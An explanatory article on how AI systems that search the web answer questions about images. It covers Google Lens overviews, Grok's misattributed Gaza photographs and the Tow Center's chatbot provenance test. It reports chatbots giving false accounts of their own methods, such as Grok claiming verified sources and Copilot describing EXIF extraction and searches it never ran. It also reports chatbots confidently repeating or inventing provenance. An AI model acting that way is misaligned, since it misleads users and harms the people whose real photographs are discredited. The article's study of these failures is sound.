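# Fabricated explanations of images in retrieval-augmented AI answers

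## How an AI system answers a question about a picture

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. The chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models, and people give them photographs of plants, receipts, rashes and news events and ask what they are looking at. The picture alone often can't answer the question. For example, a photograph of a bridge doesn't show when the bridge opened. Many systems therefore search the web or a collection of documents and add what they find to the model's input before it answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

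The retrieved text, which may be captions, articles, posts or reports, usually improves the answer. It can also introduce a preconceived account, which is a story about what an image shows that doesn't come from inspecting the image. The wording of the user's question and the model's training can introduce one too. An answer based on such an account may be wrong about the picture and still read like a description of it.

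### From pixels to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as lists of numbers. A picture has to be converted into the same form. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, describes the usual method. Software cuts the image into a grid of square patches, each perhaps 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each patch's pixel values into a fixed-length list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. A neural network called the visual encoder then mixes information between the patches, so that the numbers for a patch of fur can also reflect the ear two patches away. The encoder's output is a sequence of visual tokens.

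An AI system divides a picture into a limited number of patches. In OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32 patches, 1,024 in all. Anthropic uses one visual token for each square of 28 by 28 pixels and shrinks any picture that exceeds its limit per image, which is 1,568 tokens on the standard tier and 4,784 on the high-resolution tier. A phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels would need more than 15,000 tokens at full size, so the standard tier shrinks it to less than a third of its original width and height. A distant street sign may then be only a few pixels tall, and if the answer names the street, the name probably came from something other than the sign.

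### The search

In many products, the model decides whether to search and what to search for. In *Ask a Techspert*, McHugh-Johnson (2026) interviewed Google engineer Dounia Berrada about visual search in AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of Google's search engine. Google's Gemini model analyzes the image together with the question, chooses its tools, runs several searches at once and combines the results into one response.

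A system can search by comparing images. The one in *MMSearch-R1* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) submits the user's picture to an image search engine and gets back a thumbnail and title for each of the five web pages whose pictures match best. *DeepMMSearch-R1* (Narayan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that can first crop the picture to the relevant object. Its search tool collects similar pictures and the text around them on their web pages, and a second language model condenses the top five results into a short description of the object, which the answering model uses. A small remark in the original caption, such as "archive photo", could drop out before the caption reaches the web page or when the second model summarizes the results.

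The other route is to search with words, using either a query the model writes or its description of the picture. The experiments in *MM-BRIGHT* (2026) added a machine-written description of the image to the user's question before the search. Some retrieval programs found better documents with the description, while others found worse ones. The description may contain a wrong guess. If the model misnames a building, for example, the search will return pages about the wrong building, and those pages will seem to confirm the guess. One of the search tools in *TAR* (2026) comes with an instruction against such guesses: "Plain visual features; do not guess entity name."

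Searching can improve accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on five sets of questions about pictures, most of which call for outside knowledge. It averaged 36.0% correct without search and 62.1% when the system searched for every question. But image search matches pictures by appearance, and similar-looking pictures can show different things. Du, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning*, give the example of a plant from the mint family. The model named the family correctly without search results, but when given results for horehound, a similar-looking plant, it wrongly answered "the horehound family". On the OK-VQA benchmark, search results raised one model's accuracy from 58.5% to 62.2% and lowered another's from 58.7% to 56.7%.

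### One word after another

The system now combines the visual tokens, the question and the retrieved text into one input. Wu and colleagues wrap search results in a pair of markers labelled "information", so the model at least has a sign of where they begin and end. As the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains, a vision-language model of this type then works like any other language model. It predicts the next text token from a stream of tokens, some of them visual, adds it to the stream and predicts again.

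Vo writes this as a product of probabilities. With a question *q* and retrieved text *r* added to the visual tokens *v*, the probability of an answer made of the tokens *t*₁ to *tₙ* is

p(*t*₁, …, *tₙ* | *v*, *q*, *r*) = ∏ p(*tᵢ* | *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁, *v*, *q*, *r*)

Each new token depends on everything to the right of the bar: the picture, the question, the search results and the answer so far. The formula does not require any part of the answer to come from a particular part of the input. After a common opening such as "The image shows", the model can therefore continue with something it got from *v*, from *r*, or from neither.

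Training doesn't add that guarantee either. The model scores better when it assigns a higher probability to the right next word. Using the picture improves the score when it makes that word easier to predict, but if the text is already enough, the model can score just as well without the picture. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, point out that this score includes no incentive to preserve the image content in the visual tokens. As those tokens pass through the model's layers, they mix with much more text and can lose their connection to the image patches they came from. The experiments used two fairly small models with 7 billion parameters each, so the extent of this loss may differ in the largest commercial systems, but the point about the score applies to any model that learns by predicting the next word.

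When a model makes little use of the picture, it relies mostly on its prior, the answer that its training and the question make most likely before it processes the image. The idea has a history in image captioning, the task of writing a one-sentence description of a photograph. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) gave the name "object hallucination" to captions that mention things not in the scene, such as a bench under a woman who was talking on a phone. Between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions from the models of that time had at least one such object. In another example, a model captioned a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork", though there was no fork. The fork came from the prior, since a program given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while a program given only the preceding words ranked "fork"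 first.

### What kinds of statement an answer contains

An answer about a picture usually mixes three kinds of statements, often within one paragraph and in the same confident tone. Some describe what is visible, such as a red car, a crowd, or a shadow on a lung. Others add outside knowledge, such as the name of the town or the cause of the event. Still others describe the system's procedure, such as "a reverse image search confirms…".

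A reader can check a visible detail against the picture and outside knowledge against a source, but checking a statement about procedure requires a record of what the system did. In the design of Wu and colleagues, the model requests a search by writing a special marker, software outside the model runs the search, and the results come back as a separate block, so a real search leaves a trace. A sentence about a search in the final answer is ordinary generated text, which the model can produce whether or not a search took place.

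An unsupported visual claim is a statement about what an image shows that can't be confirmed from the image, even if it is true. The claim may contradict the image, as when an answer describes a red car as blue, or go beyond it, as when an answer names a driver whose face is out of the frame. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes the same division for captions, using "intrinsic" for objects that are definitely not in the image and "extrinsic" for objects that can't be verified from it.

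*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) uses symbols to distinguish unsupported claims from contradicted ones. The paper deals with written answers that graders compare with a short reference text, but the same logic applies if an image *I* replaces the reference. *I* ⊨ *c* means that the image gives enough evidence for a claim *c*, and *I* ⊨ ¬*c* means that the image contradicts it. A claim is unsupported when *I* ⊨ *c* does not hold. This includes every contradicted claim, but also many claims that the image does not contradict. For example, a photograph of a closed door neither supports nor contradicts the claim that someone is asleep behind it.

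### True and still unsupported

A claim that the picture doesn't support may still be true, so researchers distinguish faithfulness errors, where the answer doesn't match the model's input, from factual errors, where it doesn't match the world. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to images. A model that describes apples in a photograph as peaches makes a faithfulness error. The survey classes mistaking the Louvre pyramid in Paris for the pyramids of Egypt as a factual error, because knowledge of landmarks would have prevented it.

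An answer can be factually correct but unfaithful to the input. In a simple example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and the model answers 1998, the correct year. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a milder case, in which a machine-written summary of a news article about the London mayoral election correctly dated the election to 2016. The article never mentioned the year, and the model had supplied it from training.

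Maynez and colleagues argue that a good summary may draw on background knowledge that is not in the source, as long as the additions are correct. But in their study, human annotators checked summaries of 500 articles and found that more than 90% of such additions were wrong. The study tested summarizers from 2020, and current models can draw on far more background knowledge. Still, the same process produces both true and false additions, and readers cannot tell which is which from the sentence alone.

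When a system retrieves text to help answer a question about a picture, its input contains both the image and the text, and the two may disagree. A sentence copied from a wrong caption is faithful to the input but can still misdescribe the image, so a test of faithfulness must specify which part of the input a statement is faithful to. Outside knowledge is welcome in an answer about a picture, and is often what the user wants. It becomes an unsupported visual claim when the answer presents it as something the picture shows.

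### A flooded street

In an invented example, a user uploads a photograph of a flooded street and asks, "What happened here?" In the picture, brown water reaches halfway up the doors of a parked red car. Two people in raincoats paddle a canoe, and nobody else is visible. The sky is grey, and the only shop sign is too blurred to read. The photographer took the picture early one morning, after heavy rain in a town called Northby.

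The system runs one image search and finds the same photograph on a web page from three years later, with a wrong caption: "Soldiers evacuate Port Ellery after Tuesday morning's dam failure." The system adds the caption to the model's input, and the model writes a six-sentence answer.

| Sentence in the answer | Where it came from | Does the picture bear it out? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brown water reaches halfway up the doors of a red car." | The image | Yes | Yes |
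| "The image shows Port Ellery after a dam failed on Tuesday." | The caption | No, it goes beyond the picture | No |
| "Soldiers are helping residents to leave." | The caption | No, it contradicts the picture | No |
| "The light shows that it is early morning." | The caption | No, a grey sky fits most hours of the day | Yes |
| "Floodwater can carry sewage, so people should stay out of it." | Training | It is not a claim about the picture | Yes |
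| "I checked the location against satellite images." | No step that the system took | It is not a claim about the picture | No, the record holds one image search |

A careful user could catch the error about the soldiers by looking at the photograph again, but not the error about Port Ellery, because nothing in the photograph rules the town out. The time of day, early morning, is correct and would pass a fact check, but the model took it from a caption that was wrong about almost everything else and then invented a visual reason for it.

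If the caption had been right about the town, the sentence about Port Ellery would be true, but it would still be an unsupported visual claim, because the picture contains no evidence for it. In both cases, the answer can be fixed in a few words by saying that a web page with the same photograph places it in Port Ellery, and that nothing in the photograph itself identifies the town.

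## News photographs mislabelled by Google Lens and Grok

Google Lens is a visual search tool that takes a picture, or a still from a video, and returns similar pictures from the web and text about them. Above these results, it sometimes shows an AI overview, a short machine-written summary with links to web pages. In the summer of 2025, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that some of these overviews repeated false stories about news pictures, much as the answer about the flooded street repeated a wrong caption.

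Full Fact's staff took screenshots of key moments in misleading videos they had already investigated and searched for them with Lens. According to Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), the AI overviews for at least ten clips failed to identify fake footage or made another false claim about the picture. In four cases, the overview repeated the false claim that social media users had made about the clip.

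### Real footage with a false caption

One of those four videos shows crowds on a beach. The voiceover presents them as asylum seekers who have just crossed the English Channel: "We're having a day at Dover and the asylum seekers, it's crazy." In its original fact check, Full Fact concluded that the beach was probably Calangute in Goa, India. The shoreline matches Google Street View pictures of Calangute, and several men wear "I ♥ Goa" T-shirts. The AI overview for a still from the video described "people gathered on Dover Beach, a pebble beach on the coast of England".

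A still has no sound, so Lens couldn't have taken "Dover" from the voiceover. The name most likely came from posts that showed the same video. Having got the wrong town, the model seems to have added a true fact about it, that Dover's beaches are mostly shingle or pebble, and presented this as part of the picture. The beach in the video is sandy. A user could have caught the pebble error without knowing anything about Goa by splitting the sentence into single claims and checking each one against the still.

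On 12 June 2025, an Air India flight to London crashed just after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing at least 270 people. Another of the four videos, which shows an Air India plane taking off, soon circulated with overlaid text linking it to the crash. Full Fact's *Old footage of Air India plane taking off from Heathrow* explains that the plane is a Boeing 777 leaving London and that the video had been on Instagram since May 2024. The AI overview described "an Air India Boeing 787 Dreamliner aircraft that crashed shortly after takeoff".

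The plane that crashed was a 787, but the one in the picture isn't, and even the false text on the video called it an "A-777". The model therefore probably took the aircraft type from accurate news reports about the crash and wrongly applied it to this picture.

One of the other two overviews described footage of a burning mosque in Indonesia as being from Barcelona. The other described a December 2023 video of a crowd with Palestinian flags as footage of Pope Francis's funeral in April 2025.

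### Google's explanation

A Google spokesperson told Full Fact that the company could reproduce some of the errors, and that they came from the visual search results, not the AI overviews themselves. The search had found web pages and social media posts that combined a matching picture with false information, which the overview then used. The spokesperson added that search results back up the overviews, which rarely "hallucinate".

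This explanation fits the four repeated claims well. Image search correctly found the same beach video elsewhere on the web. But a match shows only that a web page has the same picture, not that the text beside it is true, and Google doesn't mention any step that compares the text with the picture. Full Fact had checked these clips over the preceding months, so pages with the right answer probably existed too. Either the search didn't return them or the model gave them too little weight.

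Copying a false caption may not even count as hallucination in Google's sense, because such an overview is still faithful to its search results.

Google's explanation is less convincing where the overview differed from the story on social media. Full Fact also searched for stills from an almost certainly AI-generated video of wrecked warplanes, and from clips of Arma 3, a military simulation game whose footage people often pass off as real combat.

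| Source of the still | False story on social media | What the AI overview described |
|---|---|---|
| Video, almost certainly AI-generated | Russian warplanes after a Ukrainian drone attack | "several North American F-82 Twin Mustang aircraft" |
| Arma 3 | Israeli helicopters coming down under fire over Gaza | An Israeli fighter jet dropping flares, "likely during the recent strikes on Iran" |
| Arma 3 | Pakistan shooting down an Indian Rafale jet | A Shenyang J-35A, a Chinese fighter jet that Pakistan had recently acquired |
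| Arma 3 | US land forces firing at a Chinese plane | A C-RAM, a system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells |
| The same Arma 3 clip, moments apart | The same story | "a SpaceX Falcon Heavy rocket launching" |

None of these overviews mentioned that the footage wasn't real.

The F-82 had two parallel cockpits and looks like none of the planes in the video. A false caption could have supplied this answer only if someone had posted the picture with the name of a plane that the US Air Force retired in 1953. More likely, the search found a different picture that looked similar, perhaps a photograph of old F-82 wrecks, and the model used its correct caption, as happened with the wrong answer about horehound. This would still be a search error, but not the one Google described. The model may also have guessed the aircraft from the image alone.

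The Falcon Heavy answer leaves the same two possibilities open. Full Fact's *Footage does not show escalating tension between US and China* is an earlier fact check of a clip that had the same false story attached and may be the same one. In that clip, a plane in a dark sky and a source on the ground exchange fire, and after 23 seconds a white machine that appears to be an anti-aircraft system comes into view. The C-RAM answer therefore had some basis in the picture, but the only possible basis for the Falcon Heavy answer was a streak of light against a dark sky.

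The answers about the Israeli jet and the J-35A look like guesses based on the news. Full Fact ran the Israeli jet search while Israel and Iran were exchanging strikes, and the press had recently reported that Pakistan was acquiring J-35As.

Google's description of Lens is consistent with such guesses. In its February 2025 announcement, *Use Lens to search your screen while you browse on iOS*, Google explained that Lens had for years identified objects by matching them against a database of web images. AI models now let it also provide information on "more novel or unique images", and AI overviews would appear more often for those. A newly generated fake video could easily be one of them. Without Google's records of each search, nobody outside the company can tell which overviews came from a caption and which from a guess. Full Fact also got different overviews when it repeated the same search,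 so a user who checked a picture twice could receive two different explanations.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared claims in AI overviews with the pages they cite. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reported that one claim in nine lacked support in its sources. This is some evidence against the claim that overviews "rarely" hallucinate, but the figure covers AI overviews in general, not those in Lens, and a claim without support may still be true.

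### Grok and the photographs from Gaza

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can tag it under any post to ask whether a picture is real, and it replies publicly. *@Grok Is This True?*, a study of such requests, counted 1,671,841 in English to Grok or Perplexity, an AI search engine, between February and September 2025.

In late July and early August 2025, X users asked Grok about several news photographs of hungry children in Gaza. Grok's answers attributed the photographs to other countries and earlier years.

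Abdel Kareem Hana, a photographer for the Associated Press (AP), took one of these pictures in Gaza City on 26 July. It shows a girl in a crowd, pleading for food. Grok answered that she was a Yazidi, a member of a religious minority in Iraq, fleeing the armed group ISIS in August 2014, but the details varied between answers. *Fact check* (2025), by the German broadcaster DW, quotes one that put her on a truck near Sinjar mountain on 10 August. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) describes another that credited Rodi Said, a photographer for the news agency Reuters, and gave the date as 11 August. A Facebook post that tagged Grok gave the date as 13 August and the place as a border crossing. If Grok had copied a single wrong caption, the date should have stayed the same. The model seems instead to have started from a rough story about a Yazidi girl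 in August 2014 and filled in the rest each time.

That story may have come from real photographs. Dirga, writing for the Australian Associated Press (AAP) fact-checking service, found that Said did photograph Yazidi refugees in 2014, including a girl of similar age and features. A picture by another Reuters photographer, Youssef Boudlal, has a caption that begins "A girl from the minority Yazidi sect, fleeing the violence", and the girl in it vaguely resembles the one in Gaza. None of these pictures matched the Gaza photograph. If Grok did draw on their captions, it used accurate descriptions of other photographs, unlike the Dover overview, which combined the right picture with a false caption.

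Grok also mislabelled photographs of Yazan Abu Ful, a malnourished two-year-old, that US Senator Bernie Sanders had posted. When a user asked what year they were from, Grok answered that they showed children in a Yemeni hospital in 2016. Atkinson (2025) found in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake* that Jehad Alshrafi had taken them for AP on 23 July 2025 in Gaza City's Shati refugee camp. According to AP's records, the mother and child were at home, not in a hospital.

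The news agency AFP investigated an answer Grok gave about one of AFP's own photographs. The picture, which Omar al-Qattaa took in Gaza City on 2 August 2025, shows Mariam Dawwas, a severely underweight nine-year-old, in her mother's arms. Her mother told AFP that Mariam had weighed 25 kilograms before the war and now weighed nine. Grok answered that the picture showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old girl in Yemen, in October 2018. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that when users challenged this, Grok replied: "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources."

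That reply describes a procedure but contains no evidence that Grok had consulted any source. One of the answers about the supposed Yazidi girl included a similar phrase, "per Reuters and multiple fact-checks". Adam Berry, an AI researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, told AAP that Grok may be reproducing the stock phrases of fact-checkers without doing the checks correctly.

Grok's corrections didn't last. In the early hours of 28 July, after other users had objected, it gave the correct photographer, date and place for the picture of the girl. About 30 hours later, it again called the picture "confirmed as a Yazidi girl fleeing ISIS in Iraq". Grok also acknowledged its error about Mariam Dawwas, then repeated the Yemen story the next day. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in technology ethics, told AFP that pointing out an error doesn't necessarily change later answers, because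 the model's training stays the same. A correction in one thread also isn't automatically included in the input for another.

These errors harmed people who had posted real pictures. Social media users accused Aymeric Caron, a left-wing French member of parliament, of spreading disinformation because he had shared the photograph of Mariam. Others accused the newspaper *Libération* of manipulation after Grok misidentified another al-Qattaa photograph it had published as one from Yemen in 2016. Many replies to Sanders's post repeated Grok's answer. One user asked Grok whether an account that had correctly captioned the picture of the girl was a propagandist, and Grok's answer included the words "this misattribution spreads misinformation". DW found that many people used Grok's answers to argue that hunger in Gaza was less severe than the press reported.

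### Possible causes of Grok's errors

Google offered an explanation, but X did not respond to AAP. Diesbach told AFP that outsiders don't know exactly why chatbots give a particular reply or how they rank their sources.

Berry suspected that an instruction in Grok's system prompt, the standing text a company adds to a model's input before a conversation, may have affected the answer. For controversial questions that require a search, line 38 told Grok to look for sources from all sides and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased." Berry reasoned that a question about a famine photograph probably counts as controversial.

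The instruction can't be the whole explanation. The date and place of a photograph are not a subjective viewpoint. Distrust of the media might lead a model to reject "Gaza", but it wouldn't by itself lead the model to place one child in Yemen and another in Iraq. AFP also showed the photograph of Mariam to Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral AI, and Le Chat answered Yemen too, even though its training included AFP articles. The same mistake by another company's chatbot also weakens Diesbach's broader charge that Grok has strong biases in line with Musk's politics, though Grok may well have such biases. Comparing Grok's answers with and without line 38 would directly test Berry's idea, but neither Dirga nor Atkinson reports such a comparison.

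Both chatbots may have answered from their priors. A close-up of a starving child rarely contains anything that identifies the country, and the press had covered hunger in Yemen for years before these photographs were taken. Diesbach thinks a typical answer would be that such a picture could come from Yemen, Gaza or almost any country with a famine. Alternatively, both chatbots may have found the same misleading web pages, but AFP's report doesn't establish the cause.

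### Fake footage and true news reports

The photographs from Gaza were real, and Grok's answers led people to dismiss them. Grok has also made the opposite error by accepting fake footage as real. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which studies online disinformation, documented this in the first days of a war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Grok published about 450,000 posts in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June. Nearly 130,000 of them were about the war, and almost half of those were about misinformation and verification.

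DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examines responses to one AI-generated video of a ruined airport, which had more than 6.8 million views. The uploader insisted it was real and challenged others to check it with Grok. Users tagged Grok 353 times, and it answered 312 times. Before the post carried a correction, 31% of the answers confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The share rises to 34% when it includes answers that accepted the damage but placed it at another airport.

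Contradictory answers sometimes appeared within the same minute. Some gave the cause as a real Houthi missile attack on the airport on 4 May. Others cited text in the video that read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", though the only text in it is "Tel Aviv", in Arabic.

At about 2.39 p.m., X displayed a community note, a correction written by users, under the post. Grok began citing the note within a minute and did so 67 times, although a few later answers still treated the video as real. The text Grok could find had changed, while the video and presumably the model had not. A system that relies on retrieved text will repeat a correction as readily as a false caption.

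Accurate news reports can also mislead Grok. Another AI-generated video showed buildings collapsing after a supposed Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. Grok repeatedly answered that it appeared to be real and cited factual coverage of the war by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. A report that strikes took place doesn't show that a particular video was filmed during one.

Grok was more consistent about a written rumour. When users asked whether an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel, Grok answered more than 170 times that it couldn't verify the claim.

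### Tests and incidents in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, a review by ASL19, a group that counters misinformation about Iran, Grok said that videos from the school showed a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, and that pictures of the victims' graves were taken in Jakarta. In a fake picture of a missile, Grok also misread "In memory of Epstein Island victims" as "Death to Israel", a slogan that a model might well predict on an Iranian missile.

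Grok's answers also changed with the language of the question. When users asked in English about an AI-generated video of a missile barrage, Grok described real Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. In Arabic, it linked the same video to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question. He recommends narrow requests such as "Describe only what you can see" and advises against asking "Is this real?" His explanation is plausible, but the language of a question can also change which web pages a search finds, and ASL19's examples don't separate the two effects.

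In a trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact tested Grok, ChatGPT and three of Google's Gemini models. For each claim they were checking, reporters wrote a neutral question and put it to the models just before publishing their article, then again afterwards. In results published in August and covering five months, Full Fact counted 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Some of these entries cover several models.

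Pictures and videos account for 27 of the 33 earlier entries. In 16 of them, at least one model accepted something fake, edited or staged as genuine, such as an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window or a scene from an Egyptian television series. In ten others, a model assigned the picture or video to the wrong place, date or event. In the remaining one, Gemini 3.1 Pro said real footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

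Three AI systems gave wrong answers about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. Grok identified it as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT answered that it matched footage from the Israeli outlet N12, dated 26 October 2024, of a fire on a particular street in Tel Aviv. A Gemini model also gave October 2024 as the date. Two companies' models are unlikely to have fabricated the same month independently, so they may have retrieved the same misleading page.

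The published fact checks helped in some cases. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture gave a correct answer afterwards. But two Gemini models continued to accept an AI-generated picture of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II space mission, even though Grok and another Gemini model had corrected their answers using Full Fact's article.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had reached its model through an interface for software developers, not the ordinary ChatGPT product. It also pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. If a model couldn't open a link, it had only the question and any search results to work from. That could explain why ChatGPT described a picture of a supposed rally in Wigan as "the East Lancs car boot sale" and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "the back of a bus".

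Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered when the pictures were new.

In September 2026, chatbots disagreed about an altered photograph of a state dinner that President Trump held at the White House for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Someone had changed a Getty Images picture of the toast so that Elon Musk appeared to be balancing silverware on one finger. For *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, Novak (2026) asked Grok whether the altered picture was real. Grok answered yes, explaining that "the people, clothing, room, and moment all line up with the documented event".

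The dinner did take place, so an altered copy of a real photograph from it would match the event except where it was changed. Gemini focused on the altered part of the picture, describing the fork and spoon in Musk's hand as "warped and fused". ChatGPT also identified the picture as fake. Microsoft's Copilot answered that there wasn't enough evidence either way.

### How often the answers are wrong

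These incidents can't be used to calculate an error rate, because fact-checkers choose pictures that are already misleading people and write about the answers that went wrong. Full Fact published the number of errors in its 2026 trial but not the number of questions. To measure a rate, researchers have to choose the pictures first and count every answer, as in a systematic test of seven chatbots on press photographs.

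Even DFRLab's 31% figure is for a single video. Maldita.es' *Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026), an audit by Spanish fact-checkers and the University of Jaén, examined 46 viral items from the 2026 football World Cup. The researchers asked Grok 278 times whether an item was real and received 107 answers. They added 210 of Grok's replies to other users. Of these 317 answers, 59.9% were correct, 26.8% were wrong and the rest were partly correct.

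Maldita.es had chosen the items to fact-check, so Grok may do better across the full range of questions people ask it. Indicator, a publication that tracks these requests, notes in *who gets grokked the most* that research suggests Grok may be "more right than wrong at scale", but strongly advises against relying on it for fast-moving news and images of conflict.

The audit also found that Grok was right far more often about written claims (69 of 72 answers, or 95.8%) than about images and videos (121 of 245, or 49.4%). Some of the written claims came with a picture or as a screenshot, so the presence of an image alone didn't explain the difference. A search can often settle whether a player said something or a match took place, but it helps much less with a new video that nobody has checked. In 81 of the 127 answers that were wrong or only partly correct, Grok had failed to detect that an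 image or video was manipulated or AI-generated. In one of them, it said that an AI-generated video of a dog in a Brazil shirt seemed real.

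## Seven chatbots asked where press photographs came from

*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes a test of this kind that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave seven chatbots ten photographs of news events by photojournalists from major agencies, and asked whether each picture was real and what its location, date and source were. The chatbots were Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT, o4-mini-high and the newer GPT-5 Thinking. News outlets had published all ten pictures, so a fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search.

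An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right location, date and photographer. Of the 280 answers, 14 (5%) did. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers correct. If each chatbot received 40 of the 280 queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers, and the other six together gave about three correct answers out of 240. AFP's *AI's blind spot* (2025) later reported that all seven models had failed to identify the photographs' provenance. That slightly overstates the result, since CJR wrote that none had done so consistently.

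The standard is strict, because an answer with the right town and day but the wrong photographer fails it. The probability of a fully correct answer is

P(place) × P(date | place) × P(photographer | place, date)

where the bar means "given that the items after it are correct". With invented figures, a chatbot might name the right place 60% of the time, the right date in half of those cases, and the right photographer in a sixth of the cases that remain. It would score 5%. The real chatbots had the same order of difficulty: they found the place more often than the date, and the date more often than the photographer. So the 5% doesn't mean that the other answers were wrong about everything.

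### Searching by description and matching by pixels

Reverse image search tools such as Google's image search and TinEye turn a picture's colours, shapes, textures and patterns into a digital fingerprint and look for matches in a database. If a newspaper has published the photograph online, the search can find that page, which often gives the photographer's name and the date.

The chatbots mostly seemed to search with text rather than with the image itself. As CJR describes the process, a chatbot first writes a description of the picture and turns parts of it into search queries. It then reads the results, adjusts the queries and searches again until it has an answer. GPT-5 was a partial exception. It sometimes linked to web pages containing the photograph, so it had apparently run a reverse image search, which may explain part of its better score.

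The researchers inferred this process from the reasoning and search terms that the chatbots displayed, which may not match what the software did. But some of the errors also suggest it. After the earthquake in Morocco in September 2023, Sergey Ponomarev photographed a destroyed house in the village of Azgour for the *New York Times*. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high, in Deep Research mode, which runs many searches before answering, placed the picture in the early weeks of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. The words "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fit both Ponomarev's picture and an AP photograph from that war, which shows a kitchen in Kharkiv after shelling.

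That description was accurate, and nothing suggests that the caption on the Kharkiv picture was false. The error came from treating two photographs that fit the same description as one photograph. The seven-word description leaves out almost everything that distinguishes one damaged kitchen from another, and a search using only those words can't recover the missing details.

Reverse image search can also return lookalikes, as the horehound example showed, but a person can then compare the two pictures. In *EviScene*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added this step to an AI system that checks images. The system has one tool that searches for pictures using a text query, another for reverse image search, and a third that compares a found picture with the user's. They included the comparison because material about the right person or place may still concern a different event or year.

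### How one mistake leads to the next

On 30 October 2024, Alberto Saiz of AP photographed people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain. Perplexity's Pro Search identified the place, date and photographer correctly. It started from a car's licence plate with black characters on a white background and part of the European Union's blue band, and concluded that the car was probably Spanish. Stucco walls with stone or brick trim suggested southern Europe, and the muddy brown water resembled other pictures of the Valencia floods. It then searched for the event and for photographers who had covered it.

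No single clue would have been enough, since several other EU countries use white plates with a blue band and floodwater is often brown. Together the clues led to the right event. The date and Saiz's name came from the retrieved text, because the picture shows neither. This was the only one of the ten photographs for which Perplexity's Pro Search found all three items.

Grok's Deep Research mode picked up many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt with the words "Venice Beach". It narrowed the location to Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy. It chose Italy because the other clues pointed to Europe, and answered that the picture showed floods in Venice.

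Grok had read the shirt correctly, so checking that detail against the picture would have found nothing wrong. Its mistake was to treat a souvenir shirt as evidence of where the owner was standing. The plate and the buildings were better clues, but by then they could only help Grok choose between California and Italy, because Spain was no longer an option. Venice is also famous for its floods, so a search would have returned plenty of reports that seemed to fit.

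A photograph of Pope Leo XIV, taken at the Vatican in May 2025, led to similar errors. Most of the chatbots recognized the Vatican but identified the pope as Francis or Benedict XVI, then inferred the wrong date and photographer from that name. CJR suggests that the training data may have contained many more pictures of the earlier popes. The models' age may also have mattered, since OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, before Leo's election, so it can't have learned from its training that he was pope. In either case, the models probably took the name from their prior and then treated it as something the picture had shown.

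More searching doesn't necessarily correct an early mistake. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), a test of six AI tools by the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), warns that when the first guess is wrong, further searching easily turns up more material that supports it. In the Tow Center's test, the Deep Research and Extended Thinking settings produced more answers but not necessarily more correct ones. Chatbots without Deep Research were more likely to decline to answer or express uncertainty.

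### Invented reports of method

Some answers also included a false account of the checks behind them. The most elaborate was in Copilot's answer about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar. According to that answer, Copilot had extracted EXIF metadata, the details that a camera stores in an image file, but the researchers had uploaded a screenshot that contained none. The answer also listed reverse image searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, the use of a tool that works out possible locations from shadows, and a search of US Copyright Office records. Its conclusion was that all this "confirms the image was shot by John Smith" on 23 June 2025 at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

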